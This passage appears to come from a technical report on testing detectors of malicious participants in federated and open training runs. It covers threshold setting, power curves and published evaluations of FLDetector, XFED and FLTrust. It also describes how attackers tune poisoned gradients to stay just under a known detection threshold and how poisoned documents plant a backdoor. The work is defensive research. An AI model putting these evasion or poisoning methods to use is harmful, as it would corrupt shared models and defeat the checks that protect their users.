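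Gorbunov and colleagues prevent this choice by deriving each participant's next seed from its identifier and a random number that all participants generate together. Each participant publishes a hash of a secret random string, and once every hash is public, they reveal the strings and combine them into the random number. A participant who sees the result early could still refuse to reveal its string and force a new draw, which would again let it choose between two batches. The others therefore ban anyone who aborts.

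## Testing a detector against attackers who know it

The required numbers of steps calculated so far assume ideal noise, so a defender has to measure how a detector performs on real gradients before relying on it. This requires clean runs to set the threshold, attacks of known size, and someone who knows how the detector works and tries to evade it.

### Setting the threshold on clean runs

The threshold should be set on clean runs that the designers did not use to build the detector. Suppose the designers try 20 variants on the same 20 clean runs, and every variant has a true false-alarm rate of 10 percent per run. Each variant has a 12 percent chance of raising no alarms on those runs. If the variants err independently, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one raises no alarms, but that variant will still raise a false alarm on about one in ten new clean runs.

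If a detector raises no alarm in 20 fresh, clean runs, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 such runs without an alarm, and nobody can train a large model that often for this purpose. A defender can instead train many small models, or cut a recorded clean run into blocks of consecutive steps and recombine them into artificial runs. Neither method shows how often the full-size model produces rare, extreme gradients.

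Designers should also report false alarms per run, because a low rate per update can still produce many of them. With 100 workers and 10,000 steps, a detector examines a million updates. If it wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. If one alarm is enough to ban a worker, the detector will almost certainly ban all 100 honest workers before the run ends. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the run to 1 percent would require a false alarm rate of about one in 100 million updates.

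### Plotting power and damage

The defender keeps the threshold fixed, adds shifts of known size to recorded clean gradients, and counts how often the detector raises an alarm. The shifts should range from well below to well above the size the test is meant to detect.

Suppose 10 of 100 workers are malicious and push equally hard along a known direction, and the defender tests the average gradient over 2,165 steps with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The table gives the test's predicted power for several values of r, measured in one malicious worker's gradients. Drift is again measured in standard deviations of the honest random walk on a flat loss.

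| r | Predicted power | Drift | Drift × chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 50% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.075 | 88% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 4.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Almost 100% | 9.3 | Almost 0 |

If detecting an attack undoes all its harm, an attacker does the most damage on average when r is about 0.04, where the test catches only a third of attacks. A designer who tested the detector only at r = 0.2 would see it catch every attack and would not learn how it performs near r = 0.04.

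Recorded gradients do not respond to the added shift, so the defender should repeat the test in live training at a few shift sizes, especially near the middle of the power curve. With 100 attacked runs at one size, an estimated power of 50 percent has a standard error of five percentage points.

The predicted curve is also an upper limit, because no detector can do better with the same observations under ideal noise. If designers report a power of 90 percent at r = 0.025, they need to explain why it is above the curve. The real noise may have a shape that makes detection easier, or the designers may have tuned the detector on the attacks they tested it with. A measured curve far below the limit suggests that the detector discards useful evidence or that the noise estimate is wrong.

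A detection rate averaged over many attacks can hide a detector's failure on the subtle ones. If 95 of 100 test attacks are crude and five are subtle, a detector that catches only the crude ones scores 95 percent. Even a filter that stops 99 percent of malicious updates lets 1,000 through if ten malicious workers each send one update per step for 10,000 steps. If the server then takes a plain average, a single one of these can be large enough to ruin the model.

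### When the attacker knows the rule

An attacker who knows the threshold can avoid detection more often than the power curve suggests. Suppose the defender adds up one worker's gradients along a known direction for 2,165 steps and raises an alarm if the total ends more than 2.33 standard deviations above the honest mean. An attacker who controls the worker and knows both the rule and the honest mean can track the total and adjust the gradients so that it ends just below the threshold. On average, this pushes the model as far as a constant push of r = 0.05 would, but without ever triggering the alarm, which the constant push triggers half the time. If the defender draws the threshold at random and keeps it secret, the attacker can no longer be sure of avoiding the alarm.

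Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, designed an attack on FLDetector that relies on knowing how it works. FLDetector predicts each worker's next update from its previous one and recent changes in the model, then removes the group of workers whose updates differ most from the predictions. The attacker makes the same prediction and adds a harmful change whose size equals the average prediction error, so the false update is about as far from its prediction as a typical honest update is from its own.

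Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on 32 combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious workers. It missed some or all of the malicious workers in 30 of them. The table gives the results with 20 percent malicious workers. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

| Data | One gradient per round: honest workers removed | One gradient per round: malicious workers missed | Several local steps per round: honest workers removed | Several local steps per round: malicious workers missed |
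|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 30% | 6% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the first MNIST result, the detector removed 36 of the 80 honest workers and none of the 20 malicious ones, which raised the malicious share from 20 to 31 percent.

FLDetector failed on FEMNIST even without an attack designed to evade it. When Khan and colleagues made the tasks slightly harder by perturbing the images or labels, the detector worked perfectly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious worker on FEMNIST. They attribute the failure to differences between writers, which spread out the honest updates and make false ones harder to detect.

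### Common weaknesses in published tests

Khan and colleagues also surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30 percent used only MNIST, about half gave all workers similar data, and about 40 percent relied on simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24 percent tested large federations of devices, and 4 percent reported accuracy for individual workers.

The choice of dataset and training method can reverse a test's conclusion. With 20 percent malicious workers, training with a trimmed mean lost almost no accuracy on MNIST but up to 50 percent on CIFAR-10. In an earlier study that Khan and colleagues cite, workers sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds on MNIST, and an attack cut accuracy from 96 to 81 percent. When Khan's team had workers train locally and finish in 50 rounds, the same type of attack cut accuracy only from 98 to 96 percent, because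 the attacker had less time.

Overall accuracy can understate the damage. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, one class had ten times as many training images as each of the others. An attack lowered overall accuracy from 68 to 48 percent, but average per-class accuracy fell by about half, from 52 to 27 percent.

*SoK* criticises the practice of testing each defence in isolation against a few attacks, often under inconsistent conditions. It presents a common benchmark, FLPoison, with 15 attacks, 17 defences and three training algorithms. This makes results easier to compare, but testing a detector against published attacks cannot replace testing it against an attacker who studies that particular detector.

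Attacks with the same name can differ in strength. The formula for "A Little Is Enough" in *SoK* corrects an error in the original. In the earlier example with 50 workers, this correction lowers the shift from 1.75 to 1.43 standard deviations. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) describes a version that limits the shift to at most 1 standard deviation. A test report should therefore state both the attack's name and r.

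### Attackers who work alone

Mouri and colleagues studied attackers who never communicate and do not know which defence the server uses. Each malicious worker computes an honest update and subtracts a multiple of it. It chooses the size of the change based on how much the shared model has moved in past rounds.

The table gives the accuracy lost on MNIST, in percentage points, when 20 of 100 workers were malicious. Accuracy without an attack was 93 to 95 percent. In the sign version of XFED, a malicious worker changes every parameter by the same amount and uses only the signs of its honest update. FLAME and SignGuard are filters that drop unusual updates.

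| Defence | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | XFED, sign version | XFED, main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 7.7 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| SignGuard | 5.3 | 25.2 | 24.6 | 81.2 |
| FLAME | 11.3 | 34.1 | 3.4 | 79.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The two versions of XFED use the same information and differ only in direction, but FLAME lost 3 points under one and 79 under the other. A defender who had tested FLAME against only the first three attacks would have greatly underestimated the possible damage. The attackers with the least information did the most harm to three of the four defences, so giving attackers more knowledge does not necessarily make a test harder.

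FLTrust resisted these attacks best, but the attackers did not tailor their updates to it. It had resisted Min-Max less well when Guo and colleagues confined that attack to a few parameters. FLTrust also depends on the quality of its trusted data. When Mouri and colleagues made the classes in that data less balanced, accuracy on a set of shopping records fell from 74 to 62 percent.

### How many attackers to assume

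A test also needs a realistic number of malicious workers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that the usual assumption of 20 to 50 percent makes no sense when the workers are phones. They consider 0.1 percent a realistic maximum for attackers who only poison data, and 0.01 percent for attackers who break into devices and send false updates. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so 0.01 percent is about 100,000 phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost $2.5 million, compared with $5 billion for 20 percent.

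The simulated federations had 1,000 to 34,000 workers, with 25 or 50 taking part in each round. The table gives accuracy with a plain average.

| Data | No attack | 0.1% of workers poison data | 0.01% send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because another part of the paper gives losses of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 points for false updates. Robust rules kept the losses at these shares to at most about 1 point. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested slow poisoning by running the attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of workers sending false updates. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and a rule that only limits the length of each update lost less than 5 percent.

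Shejwalkar and colleagues report the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, which makes plain averaging look better than it should. They let false updates be arbitrarily large and note that selecting a single malicious worker is enough to stop further learning. If 0.01 percent of workers are malicious and the server selects 50 workers per round, it picks a malicious one about every 200 rounds. A run of 500 rounds, the length used for FEMNIST, therefore has a 92 percent chance of including at least one. The model may be good at round 150 and useless at the end, so an organiser can get the reported accuracy only by noticing the collapse and having kept an earlier copy.

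A smaller loss of accuracy may go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a service that could have reached 85 percent accuracy but reaches 78 to 82 percent, which its operators assume is the best possible.

Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is enough protection. Their experiments do not settle the dispute, because most used 20 percent malicious workers, and the MNIST tests that varied this share went no lower than 1 percent. They also measured accuracy over the last tenth of training, so a late collapse fully affects the result. Attackers who work alone don't have to coordinate, but they still have to break into the phones.

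Khan and colleagues tested plain averaging on posts from about 340,000 Stack Overflow users. An attack had no effect when the share of malicious users was below a threshold, which the paper gives as 5 percent in one passage and 2 percent in another. Since a single worker can control a plain average, this result reflects the limited strength of the attack they used.

The small percentages of malicious participants that are realistic for phones do not apply to open training runs. One malicious node among the 330 in *Agora* would be 0.3 percent, and one person might register several. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the organisers have prevented fake accounts, and they do not test backdoors.

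### The cost of removing honest workers

A defence can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 honest workers whose data differed. A plain average and a trimmed mean both reached 86.6 percent accuracy, the median reached 84.2 percent, and Bulyan reached 81.1 percent. Krum, which keeps only one worker's update, reached 46.9 percent.

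Wrongly removing honest workers also makes it harder to repair a model after an attack. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover, which estimates how training would have gone without the workers a detector flagged. When the detector missed 30 percent of malicious workers and wrongly removed 30 percent of honest ones, the repaired model reached only 67 percent accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 82 percent without an attack. Even without detector errors, FedRecover reached at most 71 to 74 percent, so those errors explain only part of the gap. The experiment also does not separate the effect of missed attackers from that of lost honest data.

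A defender should run the detector on training without an attack and let it remove the workers it flags. Comparing the resulting model's accuracy on the removed workers' data with that of a model trained on everyone's data shows whom the removals harm. If the detector removes a hospital that treats mostly children, average accuracy may hardly change while the model becomes much less accurate for children.

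### An assessment of one run

Suppose an open run has 100 participants, ten of them malicious, and lasts 20,000 steps. The organisers assign each participant 100 documents per step from a shuffled dataset, so honest participants have the same mean gradient. At every step, each malicious participant replaces one of its documents with a poisoned one whose gradient differs from the clean average by one standard deviation along the tested direction. The model has a million parameters with equally noisy gradients.

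| Item | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Observations | Every worker's gradient and an accurate estimate of the honest mean at each step |
| r | 0.1 for each malicious worker |
| Chosen test | A separate sum for each worker along the direction of a candidate attack, with a threshold corrected for 100 workers |
| Steps needed | 3,650 for a 99% chance of catching a given malicious worker |
| Run length | 20,000 steps, enough for five complete tests |
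| False alarms | 1% per test, or about 5% per run |
| Damage possible before detection | A drift of about six standard deviations of the honest random walk, or a finished backdoor |
| Assumption most likely to overturn the verdict | The attacker pushes close to the tested direction |

The test would detect this attack in less than a fifth of the run. It would still detect it before the run ended if the push were up to about 65 degrees from the tested direction. But the attacker chooses the direction, and in a model with a million parameters, a random direction is almost 90 degrees from the tested one. A test on a worker's total squared deviation works equally well for every direction, but it would have only a 1.4 percent chance of detecting the push by the end of the run, barely more than its 1 percent false-alarm rate.

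The verdict also depends on the data being shuffled. If honest workers had different data and their mean gradients varied by more than about 1.5 percent of σ, the test could not reach its error rates within 20,000 steps.

The attackers would finish inserting a backdoor long before the test is complete. The ten malicious workers together insert 250 poisoned documents in 25 steps, and 250 were enough in the gibberish experiments of Souly and colleagues. Because the organisers assign the documents, they can recompute a random 1 percent of all gradients. This would expose at least one of the 250 swaps with 92 percent probability, whichever direction the poisoned gradients push the model. Banning the worker responsible would leave up to nine other malicious workers in the run, so the organisers would also need to check everyone else's recent gradients and return to a copy of the model saved before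 the attack began.
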